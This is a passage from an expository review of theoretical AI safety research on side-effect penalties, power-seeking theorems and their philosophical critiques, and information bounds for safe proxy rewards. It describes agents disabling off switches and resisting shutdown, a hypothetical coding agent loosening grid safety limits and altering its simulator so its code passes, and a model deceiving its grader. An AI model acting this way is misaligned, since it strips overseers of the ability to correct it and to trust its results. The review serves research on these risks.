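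Turner and colleagues rewrite this rule as a penalty. The agent gets the mean reward minus p/(1 − p) times the loss in V* compared with some default course, such as doing nothing. If p is 10%, breaking the vase reduces the reward of the fast route from 1 to 0.33 a step. As p approaches zero the penalty disappears, and the agent simply maximises the mean reward. (An earlier version of this result, in Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has the limit the wrong way round.)

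The model assumes that the agent cannot affect when the true reward is revealed. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot can prevent the person from intervening. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its ability to achieve goals may prevent people from correcting it, or move out of their reach. They also acknowledge that the distribution over true rewards is hard to specify.

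### Attainable utility preservation

Before this theory existed, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent optimises

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The denominator corrects for the arbitrary scale of the auxiliary rewards.

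In the experiments, each state's auxiliary reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and as few as five such reward functions were enough to discourage side effects. These functions work even though they are unrelated to vases or crates, because an action that makes many states unreachable changes how much reward the agent can get under almost any reward function.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids. On the first three, the agent should reach its goal without, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling its off switch. On the fourth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. On the fifth, it should leave a moving pallet alone.

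| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the environment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP that penalises only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
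| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The agent fails in the vase example because the penalty compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In that case, the vase would have fallen off the belt and broken, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt. Standard AUP avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state.

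Without a model of the environment, AUP underestimates the effect of disabling the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the calculation assumes the agent will disable the switch on the next step instead. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. Planning ahead fixes this by comparing disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps.

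AUP also penalises gains in ability, unlike the 2022 derivation, whose delayed-reward model treats a gain in V* as good. If an agent would otherwise be shut down, disabling its off switch increases what it can achieve, so an agent penalised only for losses has no reason not to disable it. Turner and colleagues tried AUP without the absolute value in 2022 and got the same behaviour on the crate and person grids, but neither grid has an off switch. They say they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to their game.

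They did use the game to score AUP, by revealing the true reward at step 10 of 20. On the crate grid, AUP did better than an agent with no penalty for 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. On the person grid, it did better for only 493, and they don't know why the results differ. When the true reward was the one the designers had in mind, AUP scored 472 points higher on the crate grid and 495 higher on the person grid. When it was the opposite, AUP scored only 2 points lower on the crate grid and 20 lower on the person grid. The large gains are unsurprising, since the designers built AUP to pass these tests, but the small losses show that it kept the agent able to pursue even the opposite goal.

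Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled AUP to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which patterns evolve by simple rules. A single random auxiliary reward function was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

### Preserving future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues reward the agent for remaining able to do a later task. Each possible task is to reach a particular state, all states are equally likely to be the goal, and a goal n steps away is worth γⁿ. They add the average over all goals, multiplied by a weight β, to the reward for the present task. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of their theorem, with a uniform distribution over reward functions that each reward a single state.

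This reward creates a problem that Krakovna and colleagues call an interference incentive. If someone is about to eat a plate of sushi, the agent takes it away, because eating it would make every future task that involves the sushi impossible. Krakovna and colleagues address this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing from the start. The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that an imaginary agent following the baseline could also do it. If the goal is n steps away for the real agent and m for the imaginary one, the credit is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. The sushi gets eaten under the do-nothing baseline, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that the method removes interference incentives in deterministic environments.

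They tested the method on small grids and counted how often the agent interfered or caused a side effect per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck in corner | Side effects in two-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
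| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start fails when the task itself requires an irreversible action. The agent then loses that reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to avoid further damage. The future-task reward still depends on how much damage the agent does. But on a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, and the neural network version still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

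Krakovna and colleagues disagree with AUP's choice to compare actions with doing nothing from the present state. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so AUP's comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door. A comparison with never having acted does give it a reason, but it also made Turner's agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. Neither comparison works in both examples, and Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose a baseline policy.

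Both methods also measure what the agent itself could do later. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the future-task reward depends only on how well the agent would complete future tasks. A robot that left a heavy box across a doorway would lose almost none of this reward, because it could move the box whenever a task required it, but a person who couldn't lift the box would be unable to get through.

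## Predicting what agents with unknown goals will do

The methods for avoiding side effects have an agent measure how well it could pursue many different goals and use the result to choose its actions. An outside analyst can run much the same calculation to predict what someone else's agent will do. Turner and colleagues built their theory of power-seeking on such predictions, and most later theorems on the subject extend it.

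### Optimality probability and POWER

The optimality probability of an action is the chance that the action is optimal for a reward function R drawn from the analyst's distribution D:

P_D(s, a, γ) = Pr[some optimal policy for R takes action a in state s].

This predicts what an agent will do, provided that it acts optimally. Average optimal value instead measures how well placed an agent is, whatever it wants:

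V*_D(s, γ) = E_R[V*_R(s, γ)],

where V*_R(s, γ) is the value of the best policy for R starting from state s. As a measure of power, it has two faults. It includes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale the rest:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

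The result is the average reward per future step that the agent could get at best, with later steps counting for less.

The main example amounts to a robot at a junction. It can switch itself off for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it can't leave a room once inside. Each room has two positions. The robot can stay in either position in the right room, but in the left room it can stay in only one, and if it moves to the other it has to come straight back. The analyst draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

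As before, a dead end such as the off state has a POWER of 1/2, and a choice between two places to stay, as in the right room, has a POWER of 2/3. In the left room, if the higher reward is in the position where the robot can't stay, the robot can get it only every other step. The left room's POWER, measured from the position where the robot can stay, is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| Choice | Average optimal value once there (γ = 0.9) | POWER once there (γ = 0.9) | Chance that this choice is best (γ close to 1) |
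|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 5 | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | 5.79 | 0.59 | 29% |
| Right room | 6.5 | 0.67 | 47% |

POWER and optimality probability rank the choices in the same order here, but not always. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north-east is the optimal move with probability 2/3. Going north keeps more options open, but for most goals it is a detour. The rankings can differ because POWER depends on how much reward the agent can get on average, while optimality probability depends only on which action is best.

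POWER also depends on what an agent's best policy could achieve, even if the agent would never find that policy. By this standard, anyone choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some ticket wins. Turner and colleagues offer a version for limited agents. In their example, two of the five final states can be reached only by actions that the agent would almost never discover by trial and error. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can steer to three final states, and 5/6 once it can steer to all five.

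### Why the theorems use permutations

All these numbers depend on the analyst's distribution. An analyst who is certain that the robot wants only to be off will find that the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a conclusion that holds whatever distribution the analyst starts with. They take any distribution and shuffle it, assigning the same rewards to different states, and call the set of all shuffled versions the distribution's orbit. A comparison holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions support it as contradict it.

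A single reward function also has an orbit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a philosopher's critique of these theorems, gives an example in the same environment. The robot values being off at 3, both positions in the left room at 2, both positions in the right room at 1, and everything else at 0, so it switches itself off. If we swap the values of "off" and one position on the right, it goes right instead. The orbit consists of the 1,680 distinct arrangements of these eight values. The long-run average reward for going right is higher than for switching off in 1,020 of them, lower in 470, and equal in 190.

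The theorem on preserving options generalises this count. Turner and colleagues prove that for most distributions, at every discount factor, going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left if two conditions hold:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available on the left into one available on the right. In the example, each state on the left swaps places with its counterpart on the right.
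- The robot can reach the states on either side only by choosing that side now.

The proof pairs each reward function that favours left with one that favours right. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards of the paired states makes right strictly better. The robot can then earn on the right whatever it could previously earn on the left, and it can earn no more on the left than it previously could on the right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each version in the orbit that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and left can never have a majority. Without the second condition, the swap might make some third action the best one.

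Such exact symmetry is rare when the discount factor is below 1. If the right room were one step further away, the discounted visits on the two sides would no longer match, and no swap of states could make them match. Turner and colleagues therefore also study agents that maximise average reward over an endless run. Only the states that such an agent keeps returning to affect its average, so the number of steps it takes to reach them doesn't matter. They prove that if there is more than one state where the agent could stay forever, it tends not to end up in any given one of them. A robot may therefore still cross the middle of a room, but it usually won't stay there permanently.

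Shutdown is a special case because a robot that enters the off state can't end up anywhere else, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for example, being eaten immediately allows only one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour dodging the ghost, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

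### Agents that do not optimise

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings favour the first set, rearranging those settings makes them favour the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings twice, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour the second set as favour the first. This quantifies "most", which the earlier theorem did not.

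Their example is a Pac-Man game that can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways.

| Decision rule | Assignments favouring the fruit | Assignments favouring the ghost | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best ending | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick the worst ending | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Usually pick better endings, with some noise | 4 | 2 | 0 |
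| Pick at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go to the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The tendency comes from the number of endings, since even an agent that picks at random ends up with fruit two times in three. Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. The result also covers quantilisers, so optimising less hard does not by itself remove the tendency. But the proof for quantilisers assumes that they start from a uniform choice among the options, not from ordinary human behaviour.

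Counting how many possible goals lead to each behavior gives different predictions depending on what the goals are about. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If an agent's reward depends on its first move, the reward settings that lead it to avoid the ladder outnumber those that lead it to climb down by four to one. If every other move were deadly, most of these agents would die. But an agent whose reward depends on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps will usually survive and leave the first room, because far more screens are available outside it.

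Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards outside it makes no difference. A method that explores well can learn to go almost anywhere that is rewarded. From this they speculate that sufficiently capable training would produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward function.

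### Agents shaped by training

These theorems count over all goals, but training rules many goals out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent learns a goal from its training-compatible set, which contains every reward function that makes its behaviour in training optimal. For the agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, this set includes both a reward for the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

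Suppose this agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and where it can't get back to any state it saw in training. The rewards of the new states had no effect on training, so swapping them with one another produces another training-compatible goal. (This assumes that the agent could not have reached those states during training, since their rewards might then have changed which training actions were optimal.)

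In this model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. Suppose the discounted visits to one of these states add up to more than one. If shutting down is optimal, the shutdown state must have the higher reward, because otherwise the agent would do better to go to the other state. Swapping the two rewards therefore makes carrying on the better choice. With n such states, at least n times as many training-compatible goals favour carrying on as favour shutting down.

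The number of such states depends on how much the agent cares about the future. A state that the agent first reaches after ten steps and then revisits every five has 0.95 discounted visits at a discount factor of 0.9, and 2.8 at a discount factor of 0.95.

Krakovna and Kramar assume, among other simplifications, that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set and that no reward is negative. The sign matters because rewards stop at shutdown, so if none are negative, an extra step can never reduce the agent's total reward. If every step had a negative reward, as in many of the grid worlds used in tests, an agent might shut down to avoid further negative rewards. In Turner and colleagues' model, the off state's reward repeats forever, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is optimal.

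### From most reward functions to one agent

Even if we accept all the mathematics, a forecast that a particular trained agent will resist shutdown, to people's serious cost, needs several further premises:

1. The agent's situation resembles the model. Shutdown closes off outcomes that would otherwise stay available, and the agent can tell.
2. The agent has a goal that concerns outcomes, and it pursues this goal competently in situations it has not met before.
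3. The process that gave the agent its goal did not favour the arrangements of rewards that accept shutdown.
4. Staying on is worth more to the agent than anything it has to give up or damage in order to do so.
5. An agent that keeps its options open in this way takes power from people.

The theorems do not directly support any of these premises. Turning a count of permutations into a probability requires the third premise, and proxies are relevant to this step.

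Designers use a proxy because it agrees with what they want in the cases they have looked at, so it differs from a random shuffle of the true reward. If we shuffle 100 different rewards at random, the correlation between the old list and the new one averages zero and is usually within about 0.1 or 0.2 of zero. We therefore can't work out how often real proxies go wrong by counting permutations.

A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward is also not enough to predict whether an agent will resist shutdown. Suppose the true rewards of 100 states are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, where shutdown has reward 1 and a state the agent can reach by resisting shutdown has reward 0. A proxy that swaps only these two rewards still has a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward, but it can make the agent resist shutdown instead of accepting it. However, we have no reason to expect errors to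 fall on those particular states.

In Krakovna and Kramar's set-up, training does not test the rewards of states that the agent never visits. This is a partial reason to treat all arrangements of those rewards as equally likely, but doing so assumes that nothing carries over from familiar states to new ones. Neural networks usually do carry something over, which can help or harm.

Alexander Turner objected to the random draw on these grounds, citing an experiment with a trained maze-solving network. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the corner and sometimes for the cheese. Turner pointed out that almost none of the reward functions compatible with training would have predicted either behaviour, since they can assign any reward to unfamiliar mazes. Krakovna agreed that the compatible reward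 functions do not predict behaviour in general, but maintained that they could still predict power-seeking, because power would help with most motives a network might acquire. This reply is plausible, but it relies on power being useful for the motives that networks actually acquire, and no longer on a count of permutations.

### Goals that cannot be freely rearranged

The retargetability theorem requires every rearranged goal to be one that the agent could plausibly have. Turner has called this requirement unrealistic. People reward agents for observable features, such as points, touchdowns or a solved puzzle. A random permutation of such a reward function would give a high reward to one screen and a low reward to another that is almost identical, and no one would write or train a reward like that.

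His remedy is to rearrange the weights on the features instead of the rewards of individual states. This sometimes strengthens the conclusion. Suppose an agent cares only about the shape it stands on, and that going left leads only to triangles while going right leads to a circle or a star. At least two thirds of the rearrangements of the three weights favour going right, however many separate triangle states there are.

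In other cases the conclusion doesn't hold. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, and that going left ends at (−1, −1) and going right ends at (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and it still goes left if the weights are swapped. Turner gives a similar example with StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources. An agent with a positive weight on some resource learns to gather it and tends to stay alive, but one with only negative weights learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. To predict what an agent will do, an analyst therefore has to know which weights its designers might plausibly choose.

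### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems would fall short even if their assumptions held. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Worries about catastrophe depend on the third. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

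In his view, the theorems mostly concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown, which explains why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop but not why it would be dangerous. An agent can also seek POWER to help people or save whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

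This is a fair account of what the theorems leave out. But an agent's resistance to shutdown can matter even if the agent doesn't want to disempower anyone. People rely on the off switch to correct ordinary mistakes in the reward function, and an agent that resists would stop them from using it.

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem on preserving options implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If the rewards for 97 Dreamland states and three ordinary rooms are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, an agent that cares only about the long run would choose Dreamland 97% of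 the time.

A defender of the theorems can accept this prediction, but then designers could avoid the danger by offering Dreamland. Or the defender can say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but it abandons the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. If an agent can treat Dreamland's many states as one, it can also treat a single state as many, which is the same problem raised by the desk lamp that split one state into two. The defender can still argue that shutdown rules out many outcomes that real agents would care about separately. This is probably true of many agents, but it is a claim about their goals and needs its own evidence.

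Thorstad also denies that permutations show much about how an agent came to have its values. The robot that values being off at 3 acts on its actual values, not rearranged ones. The theorems are naturally read as implying that it could easily have had different values and accepted shutdown only by luck. Thorstad compares this with someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more permutations that favour crime without making crime more likely.

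The comparison works because we know something about how people acquire their values. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, and he points out that language models already explain correctly why it would be wrong to give people tumours to speed up cancer research. But an agent can know what is right and still not do it. The late version of o3 surely knew what a promise is, yet it usually broke its promise of honesty to please its grader. The values an agent gets from training are neither random nor reliably good, and we can't work out from the permutation count where a given agent falls between the two.

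### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney defends a more modest claim, partly in reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He drops the assumption that agents add up discounted rewards. His agents can have any utility function over final outcomes, and the function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. An option gives an agent more power if it gives access to a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Tarsney defines "wider" in four ways and, for each, proves what an agent with a randomly drawn utility function does when one option is more powerful than another.

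| The more powerful option offers | How often a random agent picks it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and some more | More often than the other |
| A range that extends the other's in every direction | Almost always |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some more | At least as often as the other |
| A range that extends such a copy in every direction | More often than the other |

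Survival fits the first row if we assume that an agent can get whatever it would get by being destroyed if it does nothing instead. So does free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and computing power come closer to the second row, since they help with almost any aim. These results also imply that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to gain more power, and in the second row it always will if the risk is small enough.

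Real choices rarely fit the table, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options could fix this. In his example, an agent must choose between two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. It can rule out one outcome of its choice and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

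| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one outcome out | Expected utility of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless | 1 | 0.92 |
| Finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither option gives more power in a sense that predicts what both agents will do. The forecaster has to know whether agents are more likely to be easy or hard to please, and can't infer this from symmetry between outcomes.

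The forecasts become more informative when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer anything else to absolute power, and by continuity nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to matter most if some future systems have a good chance of gaining such power, and much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it is risky and requires sacrifices.

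How much risk an agent would take still depends on its goals. Suppose that all ten outcomes are equally likely if the agent does nothing. It can instead make a bid for absolute power, but it gets its worst outcome if the bid fails. The agent that finds nine outcomes perfect expects 0.9 from doing nothing, so it makes the bid only if the chance of success is above 90%. The agent that finds one outcome perfect expects 0.1, so it makes the bid if the chance is above 10%.

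Tarsney leaves such calculations for real systems to future work. He notes that precise numbers may not be needed to justify concern, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough. But he does not argue that the goals of real agents will be close to random, and he allows that these goals may predictably include values that make the agents averse to power or harmless with it.

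## How much information a safe proxy reward needs

Designers use code, examples or comparisons to tell an agent something about what they want. In "Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe", Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent before it could safely optimise the resulting proxy. They measure this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

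In this model, the agent's policy produces an outcome, which can be an entire history of events. The true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of how it came about, so such objectives are called consequentialist. An agent trained to imitate human actions has a different kind of objective. The designer sends a message about the true reward, and the agent uses the message to build a proxy reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

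Since the true reward is random, the information the proxy contains about it can be measured by mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. A proxy can't contain more information about the true reward than the message it was built from, so a thousand yes-or-no answers provide at most 1,000 bits, and fewer if the answers were predictable.

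### Two kinds of ignorance

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first is the best average reward that an uninformed policy can achieve, where "uninformed" means the policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. An example is an untrained neural network controlling a robot. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm.

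The second reference point is the best average true reward from an uninformed reward function. This function also contains no information, but the agent optimises it with full knowledge of its environment. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images, and little that people value would survive. The safety threshold lies between the two reference points, and an average true reward below it counts as catastrophic.

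Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it makes random edits, nobody will accept them. A competent agent rewarded for few outages and good results in simulation could do much more harm. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it could loosen the safety limits that trigger them, then modify the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

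### The bound

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome and V the safety threshold. Let q be the comparison value, which is the average true reward from the best uninformed reward function plus half its standard deviation. Theorem 1 says that if fully optimising a proxy yields an average true reward of at least V, the proxy must carry at least

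(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits about the true reward. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability q. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that they are unrelated to what the agent can attain.

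The KL factor grows as safe outcomes become rarer. When q is small, it is roughly V times the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to attain, so the proxy has to pick out more than one safe outcome. If each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, the agent will have to try about 1,000 safe outcomes to find one it can attain.

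Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with a simple case. Each outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Suppose 1% are safe. Each outcome is also randomly assigned one of L labels. The environment selects one label at random, and the agent can attain only outcomes with that label. The agent therefore picks the one that the proxy ranks highest.

The designer has to send the message before anyone knows which label that will be. For the agent to be safe half the time, the proxy's highest-reward outcome must be safe for half the labels on average. Without any information, each of these outcomes has a 1% chance of being safe, and raising that to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits. Outcomes with different labels have independent rewards, so the bits needed for each label add up. Four labels require at least 9.3 bits, and a million labels at least 2.33 million. Concentrating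 the information on a few labels can't reduce the total, because the KL divergence is convex.

This is a minimum, but in the labelled case a designer can come fairly close to it. With a million labels, the designer could list the first 693,000 or so safe outcomes, at about 8 bits each, and have the agent aim for the first one it can attain. The list takes about 5.6 million bits and has a 50% chance of containing an attainable outcome.

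Most of these bits are needed because the designer has to send the message in advance. If the designer could wait until the agent knew which label was attainable, about 8 bits would be enough to name a safe outcome with that label. As one remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent keep learning the designer's preferences while it acts, by asking questions, receiving feedback and observing the environment.

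### Is that a lot?

With a threshold of 0.5, a comparison value of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is 2.33 million bits, or 291 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel in plain text. Each comparison between two clips provides at most one bit, so a designer would need over two million comparisons, which is expensive but feasible. The inputs would have to be far smaller for the amount to be prohibitive, as Marklund and colleagues claim it is.

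| Comparison value | Attainability | Minimum information for a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 291 kilobytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 291 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a billion | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a billion | 21 gigabytes |

Making outcomes a thousand times less attainable makes the bound a thousand times larger, but shrinking the comparison value has much less effect because the bound depends on its logarithm. The highest possible reward falls gradually when a proxy carries too little information. With the inputs in the first row, a proxy that carries 1 million bits can yield an average true reward of at most 0.28, and one that carries 100,000 can yield at most 0.07.

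Marklund and colleagues use the coding agent to argue for much more extreme inputs. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, so specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer might need to list millions or billions of them. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes, which would be prohibitive.

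The weak part of this argument is its use of terabytes, which measure the length of a full description of an outcome. The KL factor depends on how much information it takes to find any safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, finding one takes about 7 bits, however long the descriptions are. For the KL factor to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the comparison value would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

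Safe outcomes may be that rare, since nearly every possible terabyte of logs is gibberish. But then a short instruction to avoid gibberish would rule out most unsafe outcomes. The theorem doesn't allow for such shortcuts because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

Under that assumption, an agent that learns that a blackout on Monday is bad learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in their Theorem 2, where outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of a whole group, meaning the best chance of ending up anywhere in it.

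They argue that this kind of generalisation is unlikely to help much. Their argument takes an environment without chance and assumes that the agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none of them. A group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound stays the same. It looks very different if each outcome has its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable:

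| Outcomes in each group | Chance that a group is attainable | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,330 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3.7 bits |

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on why an outcome is hard to attain. A coding agent can't control exactly what users will type, so it has almost no chance of producing one particular history. But it may well be able to produce one of the many histories in which the lights stay on, so grouping helps a great deal. Grouping helps little when an outcome is out of reach because it requires a technology that can't exist, since similar outcomes will probably be out of reach too.

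Theorem 2 still assumes that different groups have independent rewards. People's preferences have more structure, because someone who dislikes blackouts will dislike them in very many situations. A proxy also never needs more information than a full statement of the true reward. If the designer's preferences were certain to match one of 1,000 known reward functions, 10 bits would identify the right one, however hard the outcomes were to attain. The bound is therefore large only if no short description can capture the designer's preferences, which may be true but is an assumption of the theorem. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

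### Light optimisation of a weak proxy

A proxy with too little information for full optimisation can still be useful. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, starts with an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. The agent then shifts towards policies with a higher proxy reward, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence from its original mixture. The parameter λ sets the proxy reward's weight relative to this penalty. Each policy's new probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

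According to the theorem, for any limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a value of λ for which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that the numbers of policies and outcomes are finite and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out to be truly better than others.

The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus independent random noise. As λ increases from zero, the average true reward initially rises at a rate equal to that fraction times the average variance of the true values among the original policies. Suppose one policy is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which. The variance is 0.01, so if the fraction is one tenth, the initial rate is 0.001. At λ = 0.1, the average true reward has risen from 0.5 to about 0.5001.

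The theorem guarantees some improvement, but it may be this small. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer's mistakes may not resemble independent noise. With only two policies, a stronger optimiser has no extreme policy to find. But Marklund and colleagues consider problems where nearly all uninformed policies look equally good. The original mixture then includes a huge number of policies, and raising λ without limit leads back to the full optimiser of Theorem 1.

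The paper suggests limiting optimisation in practice by keeping the policy close to a base model or by stopping training early. Both methods also limit how useful the agent can be. The abstract applies the results to any objective produced by modern industrial development, but the conclusion is more careful. Developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system doesn't explicitly optimise its proxy, and the paper leaves open when it is safe.

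### Baseline value and orthogonal value

In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues proposed a new definition in "A Definition of Catastrophic Performance" to avoid two common standards. Comparing an agent with the best possible policy doesn't show whether the agent is harmful or just less helpful than it could be. Comparing it with the worst possible policy uses a malicious agent as the standard, but people usually worry about agents that do harm as a by-product, the way people who clear a rainforest harm the animals without meaning to.

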